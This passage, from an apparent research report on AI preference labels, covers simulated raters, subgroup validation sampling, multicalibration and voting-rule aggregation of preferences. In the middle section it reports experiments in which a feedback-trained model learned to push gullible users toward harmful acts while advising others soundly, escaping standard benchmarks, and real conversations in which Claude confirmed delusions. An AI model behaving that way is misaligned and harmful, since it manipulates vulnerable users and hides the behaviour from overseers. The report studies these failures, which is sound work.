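Peng and colleagues describe five distortions that may explain the result. The twins showed *insufficient individuation*, meaning that their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes and were closer to those of a model with no persona than to those of the people they represented. They also showed *stereotyping*, which the press release for the journal version, Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'*, describes as answering like an average woman instead of an individual one. Their accuracy showed *representation bias*, as it was higher for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. The twins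 also showed *ideological bias*, being more trusting of other people and more accepting of technology than the people they represented.

The fifth distortion, *hyper-rationality*, is harder to judge if the aim is an informed label. The twins correctly answered factual questions that the real people got wrong, and an informed rater is supposed to have the facts. But Park and colleagues found another form of it in five games played for real money, where the simulations made choices closer to the most profitable ones than people did. Someone who shares money with a stranger may understand what it costs, so a simulated rater that keeps the money on that person's behalf may be removing a real preference rather than correcting a bias.

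### Simulating someone from their demographics

Developers usually know much less about a user than these researchers did, and may have only a few demographic facts. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) tested this case in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, using ten questions from the General Social Survey and 16 from the World Values Survey, where their sample covered 63 countries. They compared four models, from the small Llama-3.1-8B to Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a lookup table that returns the most common answer among real people with the same demographics.

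The lookup table was right 58.9% of the time on the American questions, and the best model only equalled it. On the international questions, the table was right about 39% of the time and no model exceeded 28%. Giving credit for near misses did not reverse the result.

The models were much better at predicting the distribution of answers across the whole population, at least when Chen and colleagues asked for the probability of each answer. They were worse at predicting differences between groups, which they tended to exaggerate. Political views explained about 1.5% of the real variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to about 67% of the variation in the simulated answers. When the researchers used the simulations to find which group felt most strongly about an issue, the result was wrong in at least half of cases. Larger models were no less prone to exaggerate these differences.

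A simulated rater with this fault could produce labels that look personalised because they differ between, say, conservatives and liberals, but are wrong for both groups. Adding more demographic groups to the simulation would not fix this. However, the test covers only demographic prompts, and a person's own account of their life may be more useful.

### What interviews and survey records add

The current version of Park and colleagues' study uses Claude Opus 5.5, which is much newer than the models in the Megastudy, and compares how often several kinds of persona exactly match people's answers. The last column below, calculated from their figures, puts each method on a scale where 0% is the match rate from always guessing the most common answer and 100% is the rate at which people match their own answers when asked again.

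| Basis of the prediction | Accuracy | Progress from most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer, no model | 59.3% | 0% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% | 5% |
| Two-hour interview | 69.4% | 50% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 67% |
| The person's own answers two weeks apart | 79.5% | 100% |

The gain is substantial even after subtracting the baseline. With demographic facts alone, the simulation agreed with a generic simulation 75% of the time and with the real person 61% of the time. With the interview and survey answers, it agreed with the generic simulation 64% of the time and with the person 73% of the time.

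A simulation could predict people's answers more accurately than people repeat them, because both of a person's answers contain noise. If all the questions were yes-or-no, agreement of 79.5% between a person's two answers would imply that about 12% of answers differed from the person's stable opinion, by the formula that Gordon and colleagues used for toxicity labels. A simulation that always gave the stable opinion would then be right about 88% of the time. Simulations therefore fall further short of the best possible accuracy than a comparison with repeated answers suggests.

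The interviews also partly overlapped with the survey. Park and colleagues removed questions that overlapped too closely, but they estimate that the interviews still contained the answer to about one scored question in ten and a basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. For example, a model can infer from an interview with a full-time student that the student probably has no supervisor at work. This inference is legitimate, but it is possible only when the interview includes something relevant.

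The same caution applies to the twins that Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, built from a large German household survey. Their best correlation across people, averaged over questions, was 0.59, three times the figure in the Megastudy. With the same model and method, adding survey answers to demographic facts raised the correlation from 0.30 to 0.59. But the researchers drew the test questions at random from the survey that supplied the personas, and only about 4% concerned attitudes, values or personality. Most were about topics such as work, housing, income and migration, where one answer often indicates another. A person who reports paying rent, for instance, probably won't also report a mortgage on the same home.

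### Why high accuracy and low correlation are compatible

The original 85% figure is compatible with the average correlation near 0.20 because it includes credit for predicting what most people say, and a correlation across people gives no such credit. The same gap appears when researchers apply both measures to the same twins. In the Twin-2K-500 data, *Item-Mean Surrogates* finds that the twins reach 89.0% of people's own consistency, while predicting the item mean for everyone reaches 92.6%.

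Peng and colleagues add that the 2024 study calculated its much higher correlations across questions for each participant. Suppose nearly everyone trusts doctors more than politicians. A simulation that gives everybody a high score for doctors and a low one for politicians will match the pattern of most people's answers, even though it doesn't show which people trust doctors most.

The questions probably explain part of the remaining difference. An interview about someone's life and views on society is closer to the General Social Survey than a personality test is to a new experiment on hiring algorithms. The model may matter as well, since the Megastudy tests did not include one as recent as Claude Opus 5.5. The studies differ in too many ways to say how much each factor contributes. Even with a better model and a long interview, the simulations based on interviews and surveys were slightly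 further from people's choices in the money games than a prediction of the average choice. Their error was 0.29, compared with 0.28 for the average and 0.21 for people's own repeated choices.

### From survey answers to informed labels

This evidence bears only indirectly on simulated informed raters, because the studies compare survey answers and experimental choices, not judgements of AI responses by people who know how those responses turned out. Informed judgements could be easier to predict, since information would correct mistakes that cause some of the differences between people. They could also be harder to predict, because the persona describes someone who has not seen the outcome, and the model must infer how that person would react to it.

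The Megastudy's evidence on which is more likely is mixed. The twins tracked people's answers better on questions about using technology, but worse on questions that asked for positive or negative evaluations, and a preference label is an evaluation of this kind. Predicting someone's answers is also different from predicting their informed preferences. Someone who always overestimates the value of a product has a stable bias, and a simulation that predicts their answers perfectly will reproduce it. The test-retest ceiling therefore limits how well a model can predict what people say, but doesn't show how close those answers are to their informed preferences.

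If informed judgements do resemble survey answers, simulated individuals would add little where it matters most for atypical users. Suppose 84% of users prefer response 1 and 16% prefer response 2, and the strength of their preferences follows a bell curve whose mean is one standard deviation above zero. A simulation explains a share $r^2$ of the differences between people. If $z$ is how far its prediction for a person lies from the average prediction, in standard deviations, the best estimate of that person's preference is

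$$1 + rz.$$

This favours response 2 only when $z$ is below $-1/r$. If the simulation explains 5% of the variance, as in Twin-2K-500, $r$ is about 0.22 and the threshold is about −4.5. Fewer than one user in 100,000 would get a label favouring response 2, although 16% of users prefer it. With a correlation of 0.59, as in the German survey, about 4.5% of users would get that label. A developer could pay to simulate every user separately and get almost the same labels as from a majority vote.

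A simulation that isn't cautious enough would assign more minority labels, but many would go to the wrong people. There is some evidence that training on such output can do harm. In *Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026), simulated employees based on the profiles of real people in Lithuania filled in workplace questionnaires. Statistical models trained on the simulated answers predicted real people's responses worse than guessing the average would have (an $R^2$ of −0.14, against 0.28 for models trained on real answers). The result may not apply to reward models, which are a different kind of predictor, but it is a reason to test simulated labels on real individuals before using them.

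In a direct test, people would compare pairs of AI responses after seeing the outcomes, then judge some of the pairs again a few weeks later. Researchers would build a persona for each person from other information and compare the simulated labels with both that person's labels and the majority's. They should report results separately for people who disagree with the majority, because a simulation that has learned nothing about individuals can still match everyone else's labels by predicting the majority label. The personas need not be very expensive. Park and colleagues paid each participant \$60 for the interview and the first round of surveys and experiments, and accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1% when they removed a random 80% of the interview. Collecting the repeated judgements, which are needed to distinguish stable preferences from noise, would probably cost more.

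## How a validation sample hides errors for a subgroup

A test on real people reveals a fault in the labels only if it includes enough of the people for whom the labels are wrong. Suppose a developer's labels match the informed preferences of 98% of users 90% of the time, but match those of the other 2% only 30% of the time. Overall accuracy is then

$$0.98 \times 0.90 + 0.02 \times 0.30 = 0.888.$$

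The small group lowers overall accuracy by only 1.2 percentage points, to 88.8%. Even if the labels were always wrong for the group, overall accuracy would be 88.2%. It would also be 88.8% if the labels were always wrong for 11.2% of users and always right for everyone else.

### How many people a test needs

Suppose the developer checks one label with each of 200 randomly chosen users. The margin of error on overall accuracy is about 4 points, so a drop of 1.2 points would go unnoticed. The sample would contain about four members of the small group, with a 2% chance of containing none. Even with four members, there is a 35% chance that the labels would be right for at least two, which would hardly cause alarm.

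To estimate an accuracy $p$ to within a margin $m$, with 95% confidence, the developer needs about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\, p(1-p)}{m^2}$$

people. The developer doesn't know $p$ in advance, so the safe choice is 0.5, which gives the largest answer. For a margin of 10 points, $n$ is about 96. Since only one user in 50 belongs to the group, finding 96 of them by random sampling takes about 4,800 people.

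Asking each person more questions helps less than asking more people, because labels that are wrong for someone once are more likely to be wrong for them again. If four people each judge 25 comparisons, the developer has 100 answers from the group. But if label errors correlate at 0.3 within each person, those answers provide only about as much information about the group's error rate as 12 answers from 12 different people.

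If a group makes up 2% of users, about two of the 100 people who used each chatbot in Liang and colleagues' main human study would have belonged to it. The separate check on the simulated rater used a panel of 30, which had a 55% chance of including nobody from such a group. If the panel did include members, majority voting would have hidden most of their votes.

### Who takes part

A larger sample doesn't help if recruitment keeps the group out. Liang and colleagues accepted only Prolific workers in the United States who had an approval rate of at least 95% over 100 or more previous submissions. They also asked participants to explain their rating or preference in two sentences, and removed anyone who did not give a reasonable explanation or who finished the five-minute study in under 90 seconds.

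These are sensible precautions against careless answers, which would make the labels look less accurate than they are. But someone who struggles to explain a choice in writing is also more likely to fail the check, and may be easier for a chatbot to mislead. If members of the 2% group were a quarter as likely as other people to pass the filters, they would make up only 0.5% of participants. The developer would then need about 19,000 participants to include 96 of them. If none of them passed, the measured accuracy would be 90% however large the sample, and the results would not reveal that the group was missing.

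Developers could reduce this problem by reporting results with and without the people they removed. They could not do this for people who don't do online surveys and so never had an approval rating.

### Groups that nobody recorded

Developers can only check groups they know about, and errors may be concentrated where two familiar groups overlap. Suppose 10% of users are teenagers, 10% have a history of disordered eating, and 1% are in both groups. Labels for diet advice are right 30% of the time for users in both groups and 90% of the time for everyone else. A developer who checks each group separately finds 84% accuracy in each. That is slightly disappointing, but it gives the developer little reason to suspect that the labels are wrong most of the time for users in both groups.

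Training can make such an error worse, because a model can learn to recognise the affected users even if the developer cannot. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one set of scenarios, users told a chatbot therapist about an urge to do something harmful, such as using drugs. Most users were independent-minded and rewarded sound advice. The rest were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, and rewarded it for encouraging them to act on the urge.

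When only 2% of users were easily influenced, the model still learned to encourage harmful behaviour among them while giving the others appropriate advice. It distinguished them using cues in their background information, even when that information did not describe them as gullible.

When prompts include cues about who is asking, the model can get good ratings from everybody by treating the 2% of users differently from the other 98%. If the prompts contained nothing about the user, a single score for each response would let the majority's preferences outweigh the minority's.

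Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity did not reveal the change. When 2% of users had been easily influenced in training, the models Williams and colleagues tested scored no differently from the original. A longer benchmark of the same kind would probably not have helped, because its questions would still lack the cues that triggered the behaviour. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data improved the benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harmful advice, even when they made up as much as 75% of the data. Another language model could recognise the harmful therapy conversations, so inspecting conversations like those in the training data is a better check.

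In the experiment, language models simulated the users and supplied the ratings, and the researchers decided in advance that some users would reward bad advice. The experiment therefore shows what training on such feedback can do, but not how common the feedback is.

### Ratings from real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for related problems in 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. They measured "disempowerment potential", which is whether a conversation could lead someone to believe false things, adopt moral judgements that are not their own, or act against their values. Claude Opus 4.5 classified the conversations, so the researchers did not have to read them.

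Only about 0.076% of conversations had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, for example because Claude had confirmed a delusion about a government plot. A random sample of 200 conversations would have a 14% chance of including one, and collecting 96 such conversations would take a sample of about 126,000. Signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, appeared in about one conversation in 300.

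The risk also depended on the topic. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development. Software development made up about 40% of all use, so a sample that matches actual use will contain many conversations about code and few about relationships.

Sharma and colleagues then examined over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a thumbs up more often than average. A developer who looked for failures among the badly rated conversations would tend to miss these cases.

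Users gave lower ratings when there were signs that harm had occurred, but only for some kinds of harm. Conversations had far fewer thumbs up than average when users had sent a partner or relative a message Claude drafted, then said they regretted it or that it didn't sound like them. But conversations in which users had come to believe something false still had more thumbs up than average. Most of these users kept believing it, even though some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators as a result.

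This suggests that waiting for consequences is not always enough to get an informed label. A person who sends a message may learn from the recipient's reaction that the advice was bad, but a person who confronts an imagined stalker may take the denial as further proof. If a developer asks both for a new rating a month later, only the first is likely to give an informed label, although both have lived through the consequences.

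There are several reasons for caution about these results. Researchers identified harmful actions partly by users' expressions of regret, so low ratings for those conversations are unsurprising. Each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a different response. People who have such conversations may also give higher ratings in general. Some users may want to hand over certain decisions, in which case their approval reflects a preference rather than an error.

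The researchers also tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses. They generated 32 responses to each of 360 invented prompts, chosen as likely to draw out disempowering behaviour. Selecting the highest-scoring responses neither raised nor lowered the rate of such behaviour by much. Raw user ratings gave reason to fear a worse result, but the reward model still did not correct the problem.

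### Raters who cannot see the user's circumstances

One way to avoid relying on users' ratings is to ask an outside rater, who is less likely to share a user's delusion. Williams and colleagues also point out that a model usually can't target the weaknesses of a rater it knows nothing about. But the rater usually knows nothing about the user. Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, tested how much this matters for advice about health and money.

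They took eight themes, such as managing debt and losing weight, and wrote six questions for each, based on Reddit posts. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the questions, which contained no personal details.

Professionals with experience in healthcare or financial advice then invented clients of low, medium and high vulnerability. Each profile covered 14 facts, including age, income, debt, health and social network. Highly vulnerable clients had several problems that made each other worse. The researchers chose three profiles at each level for every theme.

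Finally, another language model, OpenAI's o3, rated the safety of each response from 1 to 7. The rating was based on how likely the advice was to cause harm, how serious the harm would be, and whether the response included adequate warnings. The model rated the same responses once for a generic user and once for each client, with access to the client's profile.

| Average safety score | No profile | Low vulnerability | Medium | High |
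|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance, GPT-5 | 5.04 | 5.76 | 4.90 | 3.22 |
| Finance, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.91 | 5.60 | 4.65 | 3.04 |
| Finance, Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.62 | 5.36 | 4.36 | 2.86 |
| Health, GPT-5 | 5.08 | 5.36 | 4.54 | 3.03 |
| Health, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.06 | 5.33 | 4.18 | 2.88 |
| Health, Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.98 | 5.12 | 4.01 | 2.82 |

On this scale, 5 means "safe" and 3 means "somewhat unsafe". When the judge saw the client's profile, scores fell by about two points for highly vulnerable clients and rose slightly for clients with low vulnerability. The slight rise can also hide the drop when scores are averaged over all users. If 2% of users were highly vulnerable and the rest had low vulnerability, GPT-5's average score for financial advice would be 5.7 with the profiles, which is higher than without them.

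One of the highly vulnerable clients is Aisha, a 17-year-old who has recently regained weight after anorexia and is still in therapy. The question was how to lose weight without a gym or an expensive diet plan. The advice in the response was to eat less, weigh oneself once or twice a week and measure one's waist every two weeks. The suggestion to consult a professional after an eating disorder came at the end. This is reasonable advice for most adults, but the tracking could trigger a relapse in Aisha.

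Another client, James, is a single father who earns \$18,000 a year from irregular work, has no savings and owes \$3,500 on credit cards. The question was whether to save or invest a small inheritance. The first suggestion in the response was to put all of it in a savings account while deciding. Kempermann and colleagues assume that he pays more than 20% a year in interest on his debt and that the account pays about 4%, so each month of delay could cost him about \$47 if the inheritance covers the debt. The harm is less clear than in Aisha's case because the next suggestion was to pay off expensive debts.

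### How far this evidence reaches

The researchers did not check the judge's scores against human experts' scores. They treat the consistent pattern across the three models and two subjects as preliminary evidence that the judge is reliable. But the same model did all the judging, so any bias it had would be consistent too.

Up to one point of the drop could come from the judge's instructions. When the judge saw a profile, it was allowed to give highly vulnerable users a score one point lower than the scoring rules suggested, and users with low vulnerability a score one point higher. The drop ranged from 1.8 to 2.2 points, so the instructions alone would not account for all of it.

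A lower safety score also doesn't mean that a preference label is wrong. If the scores of two responses both fall by two points when the rater learns about the user, the same response is still better. In this study, GPT-5 had the highest average score and Claude Sonnet 4 the lowest in both subjects, with or without the profiles and at every level of vulnerability. A developer who wanted only to rank the three models by average score would have reached the same ranking without the profiles.

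Labels are more likely to be wrong when one response is adapted to a risk that few users face. Suppose the alternative to Aisha's diet plan was a response that first asked about any history of eating disorders. A rater who saw only the question would probably choose the plan, which is more useful to most people, but Aisha's informed preference would probably be the other response. A simulated outcome would correct the label only if the simulation included her history. If it showed an ordinary adult following the plan and losing some weight, the rater would be more confident in a label that was wrong for Aisha.

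### When users disclose more

Real users often mention something about themselves, so Kempermann and colleagues ran a second study in which they added one, three or five facts from the profile to each question. They chose the facts using two separate rankings. For each theme, ten professionals ranked the facts by relevance to safe advice, and 100 regular users of language models ranked them by how likely they would be to mention them.

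The two methods gave similar lists. On average, they shared 4.5 of the top five facts for health questions and 3.75 for financial ones. The professionals agreed fairly well with each other about which facts matter most for advice on debt (0.84 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), but hardly at all for advice on substance use (0.15).

With five facts disclosed in the question, the average safety score for highly vulnerable clients rose from about 3 to almost 4. Scores with and without the profile still differed by 0.7 to 0.9 points for financial advice and 1.3 to 1.4 points for health advice.

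These remaining gaps are weaker evidence than the original drop. The judge was allowed to take a point off for highly vulnerable users, which could explain all of the gap in finance and most of the gap in health. The figures also seem to be averages of absolute differences, since some figures for less vulnerable users are larger than the difference between the average scores. Random variation in the judge's scores would keep such an average above zero even if disclosure had solved the problem. The users also only predicted what they would disclose. Someone in Aisha's position might rank her health near the top in a survey but not mention it when she wants a diet plan.

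### Stratified sampling and the worst group

If the developer knows which group is at risk, the simplest remedy is stratified sampling, or recruiting a set number of people from each group. In the example at the start of this section, 96 members of the small group and 96 other users would be enough to estimate both accuracies to within 10 points. At the \$1.10 that Liang and colleagues paid per session, that would cost \$211, compared with \$5,280 for 4,800 random participants. The developer then has to weight the results to match the population, because pooling the 192 answers would give an accuracy of about 60%, when the true figure is 88.8%.

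The saving depends on finding the group cheaply. A developer can ask about age or income in a short questionnaire, but people in a crisis may not sign up for a study, and people with a delusion won't describe themselves as having one. The developer may also have to collect sensitive information, such as a history of eating disorders, to find out whether the labels are safe for the group.

A developer can report the lowest accuracy of any group as well as the average. This keeps good results in a large group from hiding errors in a small one, but the lowest of many estimates tends to be too low. Suppose labels are right 90% of the time for each of 20 groups, and the developer tests ten people in each. There is a 77% chance that at least one group will have a measured accuracy of 70% or less by luck. With 96 people per group, the lowest measured accuracy would still typically be about 84%.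 The developer should therefore test the apparent worst group again with new people before changing anything.

The figure also depends on how the developer defines the groups. Someone who wanted a better result could merge a badly served group with a larger one. Splitting users by more traits avoids this but soon becomes impractical. Even if each of the 14 facts in Kempermann and colleagues' profiles had only two values, there would be 16,384 combinations, and testing 96 people in each would take almost 1.6 million participants.

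### Multicalibration

Multicalibration is a way to check many overlapping groups without testing every combination separately. It applies to a predictor that uses information about the user to estimate a probability, such as the probability that the user's informed preference is for response 1. Such a predictor is calibrated if its probabilities match the observed frequencies. For example, among all the cases where it gives 70%, the informed preference should be for response 1 in 70% of them.

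A predictor can be calibrated overall and still be badly wrong about a group. Suppose 90% of most users prefer response 1, but only 30% of the small group do. A predictor that gives everyone 88.8% is perfectly calibrated for the whole population. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) introduced a stricter standard, which requires accurate predictions for every group in a specified collection, including groups that overlap. Let $y$ be 1 if the user prefers response 1 and 0 otherwise, let $x$ be the information about the user and the responses, and let $f(x)$ be the prediction. A simple version of the condition is

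$$\Big|\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,y - f(x) \;\big|\; f(x) = v,\; x \in S\,\big]\Big| \le \alpha$$

for every group $S$ in the collection and every predicted value $v$, where $\alpha$ is the largest error the developer will accept. If the collection includes the small group, a predictor that gives everyone 88.8% fails, because its average error within the group is almost 59 points. To pass, it would have to give members of that group about 30%.

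Developers can meet this standard by correcting predictions repeatedly. An algorithm searches for a group and a predicted value where the predictions are too high or too low on average, adjusts them, and repeats until no such error larger than $\alpha$ remains. The search can find overlaps that nobody thought to test, such as teenagers with a history of disordered eating, as long as the data include both traits.

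*Low-Degree Multicalibration* (2022) presents this as a protection against "algorithmic stereotyping", in which everyone in a group gets similar predictions even though its members differ. It also describes how much computation this takes. The search is as hard as weak agnostic learning, which roughly means finding a rule that predicts the outcome slightly better than chance, without assuming that any simple rule fits well. The computation grows exponentially with the number of possible answers. For example, in steps of 10%, a predictor can divide its probability between two answers in 11 ways, but among four answers in 286 ways.

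Multicalibration also takes a lot of data, because the predictions have to be right at each level within each group. A developer who sorts predictions into ten bands and wants 96 people in each would need 960 members of the small group. Finding them would take a random sample of 48,000 users.

The method is also limited by the preferences it learns from. If a developer used thumbs-up ratings as $y$, a multicalibrated predictor could correctly learn that people with a certain delusion like responses that confirm it. The predictor would pass the test for that group, but training on its predictions would still harm them.

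### Why a good result for a group cannot certify a person

Suppose a developer tests 96 people from a carefully defined group and the labels are right for all of them. The true accuracy could still be as low as 96.2%, by the same calculation as for Liang and colleagues' ten matching scenarios, so in a group of a million people the labels could be wrong for 38,000.

A larger test would lower that number but would not identify the people. Each person also belongs to many groups, and the labels' accuracy may differ between them. The labels might be right for 90% of teenagers, 85% of people who want to lose weight, and 30% of people recovering from an eating disorder. If the developer knows only Aisha's age and question, 90% and 85% are accurate statistics about groups she belongs to, but poor estimates of how likely the labels are to be right for her.

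The same difficulty would remain even if the developer knew every recorded fact about every user, because people with identical records would all get the same estimate. If nine out of ten such users prefer response 1, the group's accuracy, the worst-group figure and the calibration are the same no matter which user is the exception, so these measures can't show that the label is right for any particular user.

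## Minority preferences under a single label

Even if the sample includes every group and all the raters know how each response would turn out for them, they may disagree because they want different things. If a developer trains one model for everybody, its answer to a given question will suit some users better than others, and the training method determines which users it favors.

### Two meanings of "the average user"

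Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a chatbot that helps American students apply to college, and consider whether it should mention the Pell Grant, which is aid for low-income students. Most of the chatbot's customers have high incomes and would rather read about something else, but the students who qualify may need the grant to afford college.

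Suppose response A leaves out the grant and response B explains it. Of 100 users, 60 have high incomes and are 1 point better off with A. The other 40 are 3 points worse off with A. Most users are therefore better off with A, but choosing A over B leaves users 0.6 points worse off on average. "The average user" could refer to either the majority or this average effect.

A reward model trained on these users' labels gives the higher score to A, the response that is better for the majority. If everyone always picks the response that is better for them, 60% of labels favour A, and the Bradley–Terry formula fits the labels best when A's score is higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. This gap would be the same whether A left each of the other 40 users worse off by 0.3 points or by 300.

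A's lead over B in score still reflects the 60–40 vote, but the next stage of training can erase this information. Developers usually train the language model towards high scores while penalising it for departing from its original behaviour. If the original model gives A and B equally often and the penalty has weight $\gamma$, the odds of getting A after training are $1.5^{1/\gamma}$ to 1. Users then get A 60% of the time when $\gamma = 1$ and 98% of the time when $\gamma = 0.1$.

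The figure of 0.41 assumes that users always pick the option that is better for them. If each user's choices are noisy and follow the Bradley–Terry formula, those who gain 1 point from A pick it 73% of the time, and those who lose 3 points pick it 5% of the time. A then gets 45.8% of the votes, and its fitted lead is −0.17, which favours B. The strength of users' preferences now affects the result, because users with weak preferences more often pick the option that is worse for them.

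This helps the minority only up to a point, because a user's chance of choosing B can't exceed 100%. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) gives an example in which 70% of users gain 1 point from an option. Their votes alone give it 51% of the total, so it wins however much the other 30% lose. If each of them lost 1,000 points, the average user would be almost 300 points worse off.

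### Comparing gains between people

Average utility makes sense only if a point of utility means the same for everyone. The usual objection is that choices show what each person prefers, but not how one person's gain compares with another's. If the 40 students never choose by mistake, dividing their utilities by three would change none of their choices. But A would then have an average effect of 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2, so the average would favour A. Noisy choices don't settle the comparison either, because someone who picks B every time may care a great deal about the grant or may just be careful.

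The objection is right that the scale has to come from somewhere other than the votes, but most people would readily agree that missing out on college is worse than reading an irrelevant paragraph. Refusing all such comparisons also creates a problem. Under Arrow's impossibility theorem, no rule for combining rankings of three or more options satisfies a short list of reasonable conditions. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1977 result that traces this impossibility to treating utilities as rankings that cannot be compared between people.

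Defenders of average utility often cite a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. If individuals and society both follow the axioms of expected utility when choosing between gambles, and society is indifferent whenever every individual is, then society's utility must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. This is a good argument for adding utilities, but it doesn't provide a scale for comparing them between people. Equal weights are meaningful only after someone has decided what counts as one unit of utility for each person.

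### Why standard training resembles a Borda count

With more than two responses, standard training does not simply follow the majority. Siththaranjan and colleagues study what they call hidden context, which is anything that affects a label but is missing from the reward model's input. Who gave the label is one example. They prove that a Bradley–Terry model trained on unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs ranks responses by their Borda count,

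$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} p(a, b),$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of responses and $p(a,b)$ is the share of labels that favour $a$ over $b$. A response's Borda count is therefore its average success against all the others.

A third response, C, explains the grant but gets the deadline wrong. No user makes a mistake in comparing the three responses. The 60 high-income users prefer A to B and B to C, while the other 40 prefer B to C and C to A.

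| Response | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B now gets the highest score, although 60 users out of 100 still prefer A to B. (Leaving out each response's comparison with itself doesn't change the order.) Without C, A would come first. Adding C helped the students who need the grant, but adding a worse copy of A instead would have raised A's average to 80% and left B at 40%. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this sensitivity to similar options among the known weaknesses of the Borda rule.

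Developers can choose a different rule. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) presents training losses that imitate other voting methods, including Copeland's, which ranks options by how many head-to-head votes they win. Copeland's rule would choose A here whether or not C was available, which makes it more predictable but no better for the 40.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that a response's Borda count equals its average percentile in users' personal rankings. A student whose place at college depends on the grant can rank B first but can't give it any more weight than that. So the Borda count tends to give less weight than average utility does to people with extreme preferences. The researchers point out that this can be an advantage, since a chatbot that catered to whoever had the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

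The Borda ranking matches average utility if users' deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response, except for some unusual distributions. The grant example breaks this condition because users differ far more about the value of grant information than about most other content.

### When the labels do not contain the answer

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) prove in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that no method can, in general, calculate average utility from the same labels if each user judges only one pair, even with unlimited users.

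The proof uses a minority with intense preferences. For example, suppose 20% of users get a utility of 1 from one special response and nothing from any other, while the remaining 80% get nothing from the special response and 0.1 from each of the others. A user prefers one response to another with probability $\sigma(\beta \times \text{difference in utility})$, where $\beta$ measures how reliably people choose what is better for them. With $\beta = 5$, the minority pick the special response 99% of the time and the majority reject it 62% of the time, so it wins almost exactly half of its comparisons. The other responses also split 50–50 against each other, so no method can tell from the data which response is special, although its average utility is 2.5 times that of any other.

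Gölz and colleagues then ask how much average utility each method can guarantee. Nash learning from human feedback has the best guarantee. It looks for a mix of responses that no other mix would beat in more than half of comparisons. With $\beta = 5$, it achieves at least 39% of the highest possible average utility. The guarantee they give for standard RLHF is 16%, and it can be much lower when training must keep the model close to its original behaviour. These figures are for worst cases, so they don't show how much utility is lost on real preferences.

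Asking the same person about the same pair several times would provide the missing information, because someone who picks B nine times out of ten probably cares more than someone who picks it six times. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, find that the number of repeats needed grows only with the logarithm of $1/\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the smallest gap in average utility between the options. One of their methods scores a user who picks A in $W$ out of $d$ comparisons as

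$$\frac{1}{\beta}\big(H_W - H_{d-W}\big), \qquad H_k = 1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1k,$$

with $H_0 = 0$, and then averages these scores over users. In the grant example with $\beta = 2$, the expected average wrongly favours A with up to eight repeats and favours B from nine onwards.

The method assumes that repeated answers are independent, which they probably won't be if people remember their earlier answers. Repeated answers are also scarce. Aiyer and Shao note that a public dataset of 240,000 votes on AI responses came from 90,000 users, so the average user gave fewer than three votes.

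### The sign estimator

Aouad and colleagues want to recover average utility without asking anyone twice. They show that, under simplifying assumptions about the data, standard training averages users' preferences but gives the most weight to users whose choices are close to 50/50 and less to users with firm preferences.

Their sign estimator changes the training loss. Let $Y$ be 1 if the rater chose $x_1$ and 0 if they chose $x_2$. Training looks for scores $u$ that minimise

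$$-\mathbb{E}\big[(2Y-1)\,\mathrm{sign}\big(u(x_1)-u(x_2)\big)\big].$$

Each label now counts only as a match or a mismatch with the scores, no matter how far apart the scores are. The best scores agree with the majority on as many comparisons as possible, with lopsided votes counting for more.

With unlimited data, the sign estimator ranks responses by average utility if preferences are symmetric around the average, so that for every user who likes a response more than average by some amount, another likes it less by the same amount. The majority and the average then always favour the same response. Standard training can get the ranking wrong even under this assumption. If utility is a weighted sum of features of the response, and some further conditions hold, the sign estimator's error shrinks with the cube root of the number of labels, so halving it takes about eight times as many labels.

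In the grant example, the effects of A aren't symmetric around their average of −0.6, since 60 users are 1.6 above it and 40 are 2.4 below it. If nobody makes a mistake, the sign estimator favours A, just as standard training does. The estimator corrects a distortion in how one set of scores combines many comparisons, but it doesn't help a minority whose preferences are unusually strong.

Aouad and colleagues tested the estimator on 200 digital twins from the Twin-2K-500 data. They used GPT-4o-mini to estimate how likely each twin was to prefer one response to another, across almost 44,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. They then fitted a utility function to each twin and used the average of these functions as the correct answer. The results of standard training differed from this average on about 12% of pairs, and those of the sign estimator on about 8%, even though the twins'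 preferences did not satisfy the symmetry assumption. When they increased the variance of the twins' preferences 12-fold, these figures rose to 18% and 11%.

For this purpose, the twins' disagreements should follow the same pattern as real people's, even if individual twins don't match particular people. That is doubtful, since other twins built from the same survey varied less than the people they represented. If real users include more small groups with strong preferences than the twins do, the estimator might do worse on real users.

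### Using response times

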